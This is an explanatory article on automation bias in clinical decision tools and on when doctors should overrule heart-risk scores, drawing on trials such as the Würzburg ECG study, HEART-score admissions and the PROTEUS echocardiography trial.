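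When a doctor accepts an output that nobody can check, her accuracy also depends on the tool's. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable model may keep giving confident answers when a patient differs from those in its training data. If a model's accuracy fell from 90% to 75% at a new hospital, so would that of a doctor who always followed it, and she could not tell from the traces that anything had changed.

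## What reduces automation bias

A tool's wrong output usually looks like its right output, so a doctor who trusts the tool has no obvious reason to check it. Most remedies for automation bias either give her something to check or make her think before she sees the tool's answer. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on diagnoses with a known right answer, so a clinic concerned about errors in ten-year risk predictions has to judge how far the results apply.

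### Explanations

A doctor who can see why the software gave a result should be able to reject it when the reasoning is bad. For a risk equation, the explanation is usually a feature-contribution chart, which shows how much each item in the record raised or lowered the prediction. For the 58-year-old man with a 12% risk, the chart might start from an average of 7%, add 4 points for his age, 2 for his blood pressure and 1 for his cholesterol, and subtract 2 because he does not smoke. If he does smoke, the doctor can see from the chart that the record is wrong.

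The chart leaves out anything not in the equation, such as an unrecorded family history. It also does not show whether the equation is poorly calibrated. If the equation doubled everyone's risk, the bars would still add up to the inflated figure. A long bar does not mean that treating that factor would help, because a factor can improve a prediction without causing heart disease.

Software can highlight the parts of a scan or electrocardiogram that most influenced its output. This shows the doctor which part mattered, but not which feature of it the model used. If the end of each heartbeat is highlighted, the model could have used its height, length or shape, and that feature might have nothing to do with the heart condition in question.

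Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested highlights of this kind in an experiment that *JAMA* published in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw only a model's ratings, while the others also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray. Malcom and Smith report in the university's account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and by 4.4 points with it.

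The researchers also built biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Without heatmaps, these models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, a difference that chance could explain. The heatmaps should have exposed the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians first have to understand what an explanation means. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over a rib may not realise that the model is using bone density as a sign of age.

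*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which heatmaps added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the software's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, though chance could explain the last gain. The same review found only eight studies with a low risk of bias, and one of those was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated explanations as understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings do not show whether an explanation helped anyone catch an error. In cardiology, *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also examines perceptions, by asking staff how they compare explanations from a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure.

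In a small study, *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately 23 doctors in Würzburg diagnosed electrocardiograms. Each doctor diagnosed nine: three with no help, three with the relevant segments highlighted and three with a written diagnosis. Average accuracy was 56% with no help, 66% with highlighting and 80% with the written diagnosis. Only the difference between no help and the written diagnosis was statistically significant. Highlighting raised the share of viewing time the doctors spent on the relevant segments from 31% to 50%, but those who looked longer were no more accurate, and many doctors found the highlights distracting and hard to ignore.

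The Würzburg study gave doctors only correct support, so it could not measure automation bias. It found the opposite problem, because doctors shown the right diagnosis still scored only 80%. Grundgeiger and colleagues suspect that some doctors rejected the diagnosis because they could not find the evidence for it in the trace, and suggest combining the diagnosis with highlighting.

Showing clinicians a model's written reasoning has a better record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a large language model (software that generates text). Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no help (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis with little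 or no explanation raised it by 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists notice its mistakes. However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the 7-point advantage of the step-by-step output may come from better advice rather than better checking by radiologists.

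### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

References are another kind of explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. The doctors rated whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

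Their response to the model's answer depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, model right: doctor switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right at first, model wrong: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

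Giving weight to the sources was reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the sources, so the cause is uncertain. Doctors already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously, even though they were instructed to judge the two separately.

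Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), similarly found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Earlier experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise.

The inputs are the easiest part of a heart-risk score to check. A doctor can confirm "current smoker, recorded 2019" in seconds by asking the patient, but she cannot confirm that smoking deserves 3 points instead of 2. An explanation of a conventional equation is therefore worth showing if it lists the inputs with their dates. A heatmap from an AI-ECG model that relies on patterns doctors cannot see gives her nothing comparable to check, and may only make her more confident.

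### Training doctors to expect errors

Training should make doctors more alert to fluent but mistaken output and teach them how to test it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half the doctors error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

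Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time when some of the advice was wrong. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

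If the whole loss fell on the three cases with wrong advice, doctors' scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. That gap includes any benefit the comparison group got from correct advice on the same cases, since doctors with no advice might also have scored lower than that group. The 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training reduced it.

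Clinical training may matter more than lessons about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents at two levels of training judged written breast-imaging cases. More training appeared to protect strongly against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though an estimate from so few people is uncertain. A heart clinic could combine clinical training with lessons about AI by having doctors practise on its own tool's mistakes, such as extra beats labelled as atrial fibrillation or risk scores based on an incorrect smoking record.

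### Warnings beside the answer

A warning can appear as the doctor makes a decision, so it doesn't rely on the doctor remembering a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a warning in 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the outputs of three other language models.

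The warning raised the doctors' reasoning scores by an average of 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) across cases with right and wrong advice. Doctors could have gained 15.2 points where the advice was wrong and nothing where it was right, or gained 20 points where it was wrong and lost 4.8 where it was right because the warning made them doubt good advice. A clinic would want to know which of these happened, since most of its tool's output will presumably be right.

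Both this trial and the Pakistani trial of trained doctors concern diagnosis by a language model, not heart-risk scores. The coloured light gives doctors a second opinion from other software as well as reminding them to be careful, and they could come to rely on it as uncritically as they relied on the model's answer.

For a heart-risk score, a comparable warning would appear when other reputable equations gave the patient a very different risk. It would identify patients like those in Pate and colleagues' study, whose predicted risk depended on which model their doctor used. Agreement between equations would be less informative, because several equations built on data from years when heart disease was more common could all overestimate a patient's risk without triggering the warning.

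### Recording a judgement first

If a doctor writes down her own risk estimate before seeing the tool's, the tool can't anchor her first reading, and she can compare the two estimates. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first has reduced over-reliance in earlier research.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who consulted the AI first with clinicians who used it as a second opinion. Consulting the AI first raised diagnostic scores by 9.9 points over ordinary resources, and using it as a second opinion raised them by 6.8. Chance could explain the 3-point difference, so the trial gives no clear reason to prefer either order for overall accuracy. One order could still lead to fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong, which average scores might not show.

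Recording an answer before seeing the model's advice is not enough by itself. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study did this, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted. They also failed to adopt the model's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own was wrong. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, so judging first may lead them to reject good advice. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much of either problem the order caused or prevented.

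The time required is easier to estimate. If a doctor takes 30 seconds to record her judgement and does so for 20 patients a day, she spends 10 minutes a day on it. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest a quicker version, in which the tool gives its reading only on request, so doctors can follow their usual routine without interruption. However, a doctor who never asked would get no help from the tool, and in Würzburg the written diagnosis improved results by 24 percentage points.

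A doctor's own estimate of ten-year risk is a poor check on the equation's, because few doctors can estimate such a risk well without help. If she guesses 5% and the equation gives 12%, the equation is probably closer. She would do better to record, before seeing the score, what she knows first-hand, such as today's blood pressure and whether the patient smokes, and what treatment she would recommend, as doctors in SMART-CCTA-1 do. If she then changes her plan after seeing the score, that could prompt her to check the inputs before she acts.

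### Several answers or none

A list of possible diagnoses should discourage the doctor from settling on one too soon. Doctors in Brno did well with lists of four, but the right answer was always on the list. Spitzer and colleagues tested lists of five written by GPT-4, including its mistakes. Radiologists with a list were only 2.5 points more accurate than those with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

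The lists may have failed because they diluted good advice. The right diagnosis came first in 65% of them and was missing from 20%, while a single diagnosis from the same model was right 75% of the time. The lists also averaged 209 words, compared with 63 for the standard output. At 200 words a minute, each case would take about a minute to read instead of 20 seconds.

A tool can also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. The clinician then relies on her own judgement, with no wrong answer to mislead her. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians treating simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The software rated three possible causes separately and notified the clinician when it withheld a rating. Withholding ratings reduced the harm from automation bias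 overall, but clinicians also missed more patients who needed treatment, perhaps because some took a missing rating as a sign that nothing was wrong.

The experiment assumed that the software could identify potentially harmful predictions. Real software would also withhold some correct predictions. The hypothetical doctor from the previous section was right 70% of the time without the tool, 92% when she saw a correct prediction and 40% when she saw a wrong one. Suppose her tool withholds 200 predictions, 60 of which would have been wrong.

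| Withheld outputs | Doctor right if she had seen them | Doctor right without them |
|---|---|---|
| 140 that were right | 129 | 98 |
| 60 that were wrong | 24 | 42 |
| All 200 | 153 | 140 |

Withholding the tool's outputs spares the doctor 18 mistakes on cases the tool got wrong but leads to 31 more on cases it got right, so she gets 13 fewer answers right overall. Withholding helps her only if more than about 42% of the withheld outputs would have been wrong. The true threshold is probably higher, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for doctors too, and she may be right less than 70% of the time on them.

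Withholding scores also takes up the clinician's time, since she has to work out those 200 cases herself. With a heart-risk score, the practical danger is that someone reads a blank box as low risk. The message "No score: this equation is not valid for type 1 diabetes" would be safer, especially if the screen also named the assessment to use instead.

### Feedback on forecasts

Doctors learn which automated readings to distrust by finding out which ones were wrong, but they seldom find this out for a ten-year forecast. The patient may move to another practice, or be treated for a heart attack at a hospital that never informs the doctor who calculated the score. Even with perfect follow-up, one patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted risk of 12% was right.

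Doctors may draw the wrong lesson from individual cases. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes became sceptical and then relied on it too little. Even an accurate forecasting tool can seem to have made a mistake. A doctor who reassured a man with a 4% risk and then hears that he has had a heart attack may stop trusting the equation, even though it predicted that 4 in every 100 such men would have an event.

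Clinics could instead report results for groups. A practice with 500 patients and an average predicted ten-year risk of 12% should expect about 60 events in ten years, or roughly 12 in the first two if events are spread evenly. Chance alone could easily make that 6 or 19. If the equation predicted twice everyone's true risk, the practice should expect 6 events in two years but could see about 2 to 11. Because these ranges overlap, one practice could not reliably tell an accurate equation from one that doubles the risk.

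Fifty such practices together would expect to see 600 events if the equation were accurate and 300 if it doubled the risk, a difference they could easily detect. The report would have to allow for treatment, or doctors might mistake the benefit of their own prescribing for an error in the equation. If half the patients took a drug that prevents a quarter of events, the expected number would fall from 600 to 525.

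Other feedback could arrive within weeks. A practice could check the data behind 20 recent scores against what patients reported and staff measured at the appointment, then tell the doctors, for example, that four scores used an outdated smoking record. A hospital could send each doctor the ultrasound results of patients whose AI-ECG result indicated a weak heart. It should also scan some patients with negative results, so that doctors learn about the patients the software missed as well as the false alarms. Researchers would still need to test whether doctors who receive such reports check later scores more carefully.

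### Loss of skill

A doctor who lets the machine read most traces may gradually become worse at reading them, and then less able to catch its errors. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence for this loss as still at an early stage. They also acknowledge that a doctor might instead learn from the tool and make better decisions even after losing access to it.

In cardiology the evidence is indirect. Over the years, doctors in Los Angeles changed a smaller share of automated electrocardiogram reports, but this could be because the software improved or because the doctors became worse at reading electrocardiograms. Swedish general practitioners missed many errors in automated reports that a cardiologist then caught. This suggests that practice at reading matters, but not that using automated reports had weakened their skill. Neither study tested how well regular users read electrocardiograms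 without the software.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

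Junior doctors may be at greater risk, because they could fail to acquire the skill at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which a wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as low as that of beginners. Very experienced readers were less affected. If resistance to wrong advice takes many years of independent reading, a trainee who always sees the machine's answer first may never develop it.

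With conventional risk equations, doctors risk losing the skills they need to check a score, such as taking a family history or noticing that a blood pressure is implausible. Reading electrocardiograms takes regular practice, which a hospital can build into ordinary work. If a doctor reads 50 traces a week, the software could hide its diagnosis on five of them until she has recorded her own. Over 50 working weeks she would read 250 traces unaided, and the hospital could track her accuracy. Her patients would still benefit from the software's reading, because she would see it before signing the report.

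## When a doctor should overrule the score

A doctor who reads traces well and checks her inputs will still sometimes think a score is wrong for her patient. If she acts on that judgment, for instance by admitting a man the tool rates as low risk, she overrides the score. People usually defend overrides by arguing that doctors know relevant facts the tool lacks and weigh them well, so overrides improve decisions on average. Psychologists have tested similar claims about experts since the 1950s, and the experts have usually done poorly.

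Doctors sometimes overrule a score even though they accept the number. QRISK3 might give an 82-year-old woman with advanced cancer a 30% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Her general practitioner can believe that figure and still not offer a statin, since she is unlikely to live long enough to benefit. A doctor can also accept the score of a man who had muscle pain on two different statins, but not prescribe a third because he doesn't want one. The decision is harder when the doctor thinks the risk estimate itself is wrong.

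### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick with the 90%, even if the equation is excellent for professors in general.

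A man of 50 might have a QRISK3 score of 5%, while a chest scan for a persistent cough shows heavy calcium deposits in his coronary arteries. The calcium is direct evidence of artery disease, but QRISK3 does not use scans, so his score does not take it into account.

True broken legs are rare, but people think they see them often. Most of what a doctor might add, such as a stressful job or a tired appearance, is only weakly related to heart attacks or overlaps with items already in the equation. A broken leg is different because anyone can verify it and its effect is obvious without statistical analysis. In a 1957 article, Meehl wrote that he would trust his own judgement over a formula when the situation was as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom.

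Many patients can have a condition that a risk equation omits, even if each omitted condition is rare. If an equation omits 50 unrelated conditions that each affect 1 patient in 500, about 1 patient in 10 has at least one of them. Omissions also change between versions. A doctor who raised a QRISK2 estimate because a patient was on corticosteroids was right to do so, but doing the same with QRISK3 would be a mistake because it already includes corticosteroid use.

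### Weighing what the doctor knows

A relevant fact helps only if the doctor gives it roughly the right weight. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts by informal thought, from mechanical prediction, in which an equation or fixed rule combines them. In his 1954 book, Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two methods and found almost none that favoured the clinician.

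In a later meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which gives doctors a reason to be less confident in predictions based on talking to the patient.

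People seem to be good at collecting information but poor at combining it. A doctor can notice breathlessness that isn't in any record, but she may give it far more weight in the week after a breathless patient died, whereas an equation weights each item the same way every time.

These studies compared clinicians with equations, whereas a doctor considering an override already has the equation's result and wants to add information to it. Clinicians did better in only 8 of the 136 studies, and Grove and Meehl themselves suggest that this was probably due to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. A doctor who knows a broken-leg fact also has more information than the formula. An emergency doctor often learns within hours whether her suspicion was right, so her adjustments deserve more trust than a general practitioner's adjustments to a ten-year risk.

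Even a doctor who correctly overrides the score whenever she knows a decisive fact that the tool lacks may not improve decisions overall. Suppose she knows such a fact about 20 of her 1,000 patients and corrects the decision for all 20. She also overrides the score for 60 others on a hunch, which improves the decision for 20 of them and worsens it for 40. Her 80 overrides make 40 decisions better and 40 worse. But some mistakes are more serious than others. An unnecessary night in hospital does much less harm than sending someone home with a heart attack, so a cautious override can be worthwhile even if it usually proves unnecessary.

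### Adding one fact to a 6% risk

If people collect facts well but combine them badly, the doctor should supply the new fact and use arithmetic to combine it with the score. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 6% risk is odds of 6 to 94, or about 0.064. A fact that doubles the odds raises them to about 0.128. Dividing 0.128 by 1.128 gives a risk of about 11%, which is above a 10% treatment threshold.

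That result is correct only if the fact is independent of what the equation already uses or, more exactly, if it doubles the odds among people with the same score. The table shows how much the answer changes when it doesn't.

| The fact | Correct risk |
|---|---|
| Doubles the odds among people with the same score | 11.3% |
| Doubles the odds, but the score already includes it | 6% |
| Doubles the odds in the population, but raises them by only 30% among people with similar inputs | 7.7% |
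| Doubles the odds compared with people who lack it, and 1 in 4 people with this score has it | 9.3% |

Doctors can easily count family history twice when they adjust a QRISK3 score. The calculator, used in England, already includes whether a parent, brother or sister had heart disease before the age of 60. Suppose a man whose father had a heart attack at 50 scores 6%, and that this family history doubled his odds. Without it, he would have scored about 3%. A doctor who doubles the odds again gets 11%, and offers a statin based on a risk the man doesn't have. An American doctor using PREVENT could reasonably make this adjustment, because PREVENT leaves out family history.

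A risk factor that a score omits often overlaps partly with the factors it includes. QRISK3 leaves out physical inactivity but includes blood pressure and weight, which inactivity raises. An inactive man's score therefore already reflects some of the harm, and the doctor should adjust only for the rest. Two omitted factors can also overlap with each other. Suppose a patient with a PREVENT risk of 6% has high lipoprotein(a), an inherited blood fat that promotes artery disease, and a brother who had an early heart attack. Doubling the odds for the lipoprotein(a) raises the risk to about 11%, and doubling them again for the brother raises it to 20%. But the same inherited fat may have caused the brother's heart attack, so the right figure is probably between the two.

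The 9.3% in the last row corrects for a less familiar error. When an equation omits a fact, its 6% estimate is an average over people who have it and people who don't. If a quarter of them have it, their risk is about 9.3% and the rest are at about 4.9%. Research papers usually compare people who have a risk factor with people who lack it, so a doctor who applies the published doubling of the odds to the 6% average overestimates the risk. She should also lower the estimate for patients without the fact, which few doctors would think of doing. If she raises a quarter of her patients to 11.3% and leaves the others at 6%, her average estimate is 7.3% for a group whose true risk is 6%.

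### Patients admitted despite a low HEART score

Emergency departments provide the best recent evidence on real overrides. The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items (history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin). A total below 4 out of 10 counts as low risk, and most of these patients go home. In *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 33,392 people with low scores at six departments in one American health system. Doctors admitted 2,101 of them (6.3%) anyway.

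| Within 30 days | Admitted despite a low score | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,101 | 31,291 |
| Death from any cause | 10 (0.48%) | 20 (0.06%) |
| Heart attack | 1 (0.05%) | 11 (0.04%) |
| Procedure to open or bypass an artery | 29 (1.38%) | 49 (0.16%) |
| Any of these | 40 (1.90%) | 80 (0.26%) |

The patients whom doctors admitted had more events. After adjustment for age, total score, heart failure, kidney disease and other factors, their odds of an event were still about five times as high as those of patients who were not admitted (confidence interval 3.4 to 7.8).

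The fivefold figure overstates how much of this came from knowledge outside the score. A total of 3 can come from age and risk factors alone, or it can include 2 points for a very high troponin. Doctors admitted 19 of the 21 patients who had those 2 points. Because Wang and colleagues adjusted only for the total, their model treats both kinds of patient as equally ill. Patients whose troponin rose or fell between tests were also far more likely to be admitted, and the score leaves out such changes because it uses only the last result. The study's abstract lists this trend among the adjustments, but the model in the paper omits it. The doctors did know something that the score lacked, as the defence of overrides requires, but part of it was the change in troponin, which a revised score could include.

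The comparison does not show that admission helped anyone. Most of the events in the admitted group were procedures, and being in hospital makes a procedure more likely. An admitted patient has more tests, the tests show a narrowed artery, and a cardiologist opens it. The same patient, if sent home, might have had no procedure within 30 days and would then count as event-free. An override can therefore lead to the event that seems to justify it. Heart attacks were equally rare in both groups. Deaths were more common among those admitted, but there were only ten, and some may have been unrelated to the heart. The researchers may also have missed events in people who went home and later attended a different hospital.

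Other features of the study bias it against the doctors. If admission prevented some heart attacks, the table would not show that success. Wang and colleagues also excluded patients whose final diagnosis was not heart disease (for example, a blood clot in the lung or a torn aorta). The data therefore omit some of the best overrides, such as when a doctor ignored a low score because she correctly suspected a torn aorta.

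In all these overrides, the doctor was more cautious than the score. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues suggests that doctors miss more events when they justify early discharge by unaided judgement than when they use structured scores. So even if a department trusts its doctors to admit patients with low scores, this evidence gives it no reason to trust them equally to discharge patients with high scores.

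### PROTEUS and the software that cardiologists set aside

In PROTEUS, a British trial, the result that doctors could override came from machine-learning software, EchoGo Pro, rather than a points score. The software was used with stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart at rest and then under stress from exercise or a drug. A part of the heart wall that moves poorly under stress may be supplied by a narrowed artery. EchoGo Pro classed each patient as having a high or low probability of severe coronary disease, and its report arrived 15 to 20 minutes after the scan, according to the trial's protocol, *PROTEUS Study* (Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, 2023). The doctor then decided whether to refer the patient for angiography, an invasive test that shows the arteries directly. The trial mostly concerned diagnosis, though it also counted heart attacks and deaths over the next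 six months.

*PROTEUS* (Upton, Akerman and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 2,213 patients at 20 centres. The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that decisions with the software were at most 0.05 worse on the C-statistic than ordinary decisions. The C-statistic was 0.63 with the software and 0.55 without it. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.22 worse to 0.39 better, so the trial could not rule out substantial harm or show a benefit.

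The interval is wide because the trial could count few patients with disease. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 27 of 36 referrals were correct without the software and 34 of 49 with it. Among patients whom doctors did not refer, MedImaging's *AI May Benefit Decision Making in Less Experienced Clinicians Assessing Heart Ultrasounds* reports 22 later events without the software and 19 with it. Doctors thus identified 27 of 49 patients without it (55%) and 34 of 53 with it (64%), a difference that chance could easily explain. In *PROTEUS*, the manufacturer, Ultromics, blames a referral rate of only about 8%. The published rate is lower, at 3.8% (85 of 2,213 patients).

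Claims that the software helped less experienced doctors also call for caution. In centres that perform few of these scans, the C-statistic was 0.58 with the software and 0.33 without it, according to Medicom. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority compared to clinician judgment alone*, call this difference significant, but its confidence interval (0.02 worse to 0.62 better) includes zero.

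PROTEUS did not test overrides, because every doctor in the software group was free to ignore the report. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026), Mahdavi, White and colleagues examined how often doctors and software disagreed in 854 patients from that group. The doctor and the software agreed on 512 patients and disagreed on 113. The software rejected the scans of another 222 (26%) because of poor image quality, and the doctor reached no conclusion on the remaining 7.

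The doctor and the software agreed in 512 of the 625 cases where both gave a clear verdict (82%). Because most patients had no sign of disease, the two would have agreed about 74% of the time even if each had reported disease at random, as often as it actually did. Of the 115 patients in whom the doctor saw disease and the software gave a result, the software agreed on only 38.

Agreement between the software and cardiologists was lower in patients with several illnesses. It was 74% in people with diabetes and 72% in people who already had coronary disease, compared with 84% in people without each condition. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the software analyses only images, while cardiologists also use the patient's history. The history could make a cardiologist more accurate, since a patient with diabetes is more likely to have narrowed arteries than a patient without it who has the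 same scan. It could also lead her to see disease because she expects it. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and the comparisons don't separate the effect of diabetes from that of other conditions that often accompany it.

When the software rejects a scan, the doctor has to interpret it without the software's result. Doctors found only 10 of the 854 scans inconclusive, and they diagnosed disease in 38 of the 222 that the software rejected. That rate of 17% is close to the 18% among accepted scans, so a rejection is no sign that a patient is less likely to have disease. The software was more likely to reject scans from men than from women, and from people with a family history of coronary disease than from those without.

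### Why the cardiologists felt vindicated

Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, interviewed 16 clinicians at two English hospitals that had tried EchoGo Pro, one of which was a PROTEUS centre. When the software's result differed from their own reading, the clinicians treated the patient according to their own reading. They were annoyed when it rejected images they considered usable. Some remembered patients whom the software had classed as low risk but in whom further tests found serious disease, and none could remember a case in which the software had been right and they had been wrong.

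Doctors' memories of correctly overruling the software are weaker evidence than they seem. When a doctor suspects disease and the software doesn't indicate it, she orders an angiogram, which can prove her right. When only the software indicates disease, she usually sends the patient home without a test that could prove her wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues' data include 77 disagreements of the first kind and 36 of the second. A department that follows up only the patients its doctors worry about will mostly hear about cases in which the doctors were right.

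Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists, recruited through a survey company, about AI in general. On average, they would want to be 69% confident that a patient had coronary disease before ignoring software that found none, and 65% confident that a patient did not have it before ignoring software that found it. Most said they would respond to a disagreement by ordering more tests, asking a colleague or rechecking the records. Those steps are sensible when the disagreement is about a present disease, but they are little help with a ten-year forecast. The survey also covers only what doctors expect to do, and the experiments on automation bias show that they sometimes accept wrong output.

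### Good reasons and bad ones

Many doctors seldom have to decide whether to overrule a score because they rarely or never calculate one. In *Barriers to apply cardiovascular prediction rules in primary care*, Eichler, Zoller and colleagues (2007) surveyed Swiss general physicians and received 356 usable replies, a response rate of about half. About 74% rarely or never used heart-risk equations. Of these doctors, 58% thought a single number did not reflect the patient's complex situation, 57% said the results often did not help them decide, 54% feared overtreatment with statins, and 51% said they knew their patients well enough to estimate risk correctly without an equation.

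The survey is old, and practice software now calculates many scores automatically, but the recent British studies found similar reasons. Cardiologists in Mahdavi and colleagues' survey worried that AI lacks the patient's context and leads to unnecessary treatment, and some mentioned their legal liability. The clinicians Baillie and colleagues interviewed doubted that the developers had used images like their own.

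"The patient is too complex for one number" is a sound reason to overrule the score if the doctor can name the complication and the equation omits it. Without a named fact, the same reasoning would justify distrusting every score for every patient. Eichler and colleagues found that 46% of doctors who didn't use the score relied on single risk factors instead, which is cruder than the equation they rejected. A doctor who prescribes a statin for high cholesterol alone may also cause the overtreatment she fears, because a young non-smoker with high cholesterol can have a low overall risk.

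It was reasonable to fear overtreatment when some equations overpredicted risk, as the older American ones seem to have done. The remedy is to recalibrate the equation or change the threshold for everyone. If each doctor privately discounts the score by a different amount, patients with the same risk get different treatment depending on whom they see.

A doctor's confidence that she knows her patient is the weakest of the common reasons for overruling the score. In Susanto's Indonesian experiment, doctors without help got the risk level right less than half the time, and knowing one patient for years doesn't teach a doctor what happens to 100 people like him over ten years. It does help her notice changes. If a man who used to walk to the surgery now comes by taxi because he gets breathless, she can investigate the breathlessness, which is a better use of her knowledge than guessing his risk.

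Doctors' explanations may also leave out influences they don't notice. In the HEART study, patients at one hospital had a fifth of the odds of admission that similar patients had at another. Unrecorded differences between the patients could explain some of that gap, but local custom and the number of free beds probably matter too. Compared with white patients with similar measured features, Black patients had 25% lower odds of admission and Hispanic patients had 30% lower odds. Black patients also had fewer later events, so this doesn't prove unfair treatment, but a hospital would want to know whether its doctors, when in doubt, are equally willing to admit patients from each group.

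### Keeping a record of overrides

A clinic can find out whether its overrides help only if someone records them. Ideally, each record takes less than a minute to write and is made before anyone knows the outcome.

| Entry | What the clinic can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The score, the tool's version and the inputs | Whether a wrong input explained the disagreement |
| The doctor's plan before and after seeing the score | Whether the score had any influence |
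| The fact behind the override, in a few words | Whether the tool already includes that fact |
| Her own estimate of the risk | Whether her adjustments are too large |
| Whether she disputes the risk or only the treatment | Which overrides are claims about prediction |
| What she did, and the outcome by a fixed date | Whether the patients she worried about had more events |

The clinic needs the same follow-up for patients with similar scores whose doctors did not override them, or it will repeat the mistake of learning only from patients who had an angiogram. PROTEUS is a useful model. Woodward and colleagues planned to record changes in doctors' decisions and confidence, and to have a committee judge each outcome without seeing the scan result or the software's report. The clinic's record should also include rejected scans and blank scores.

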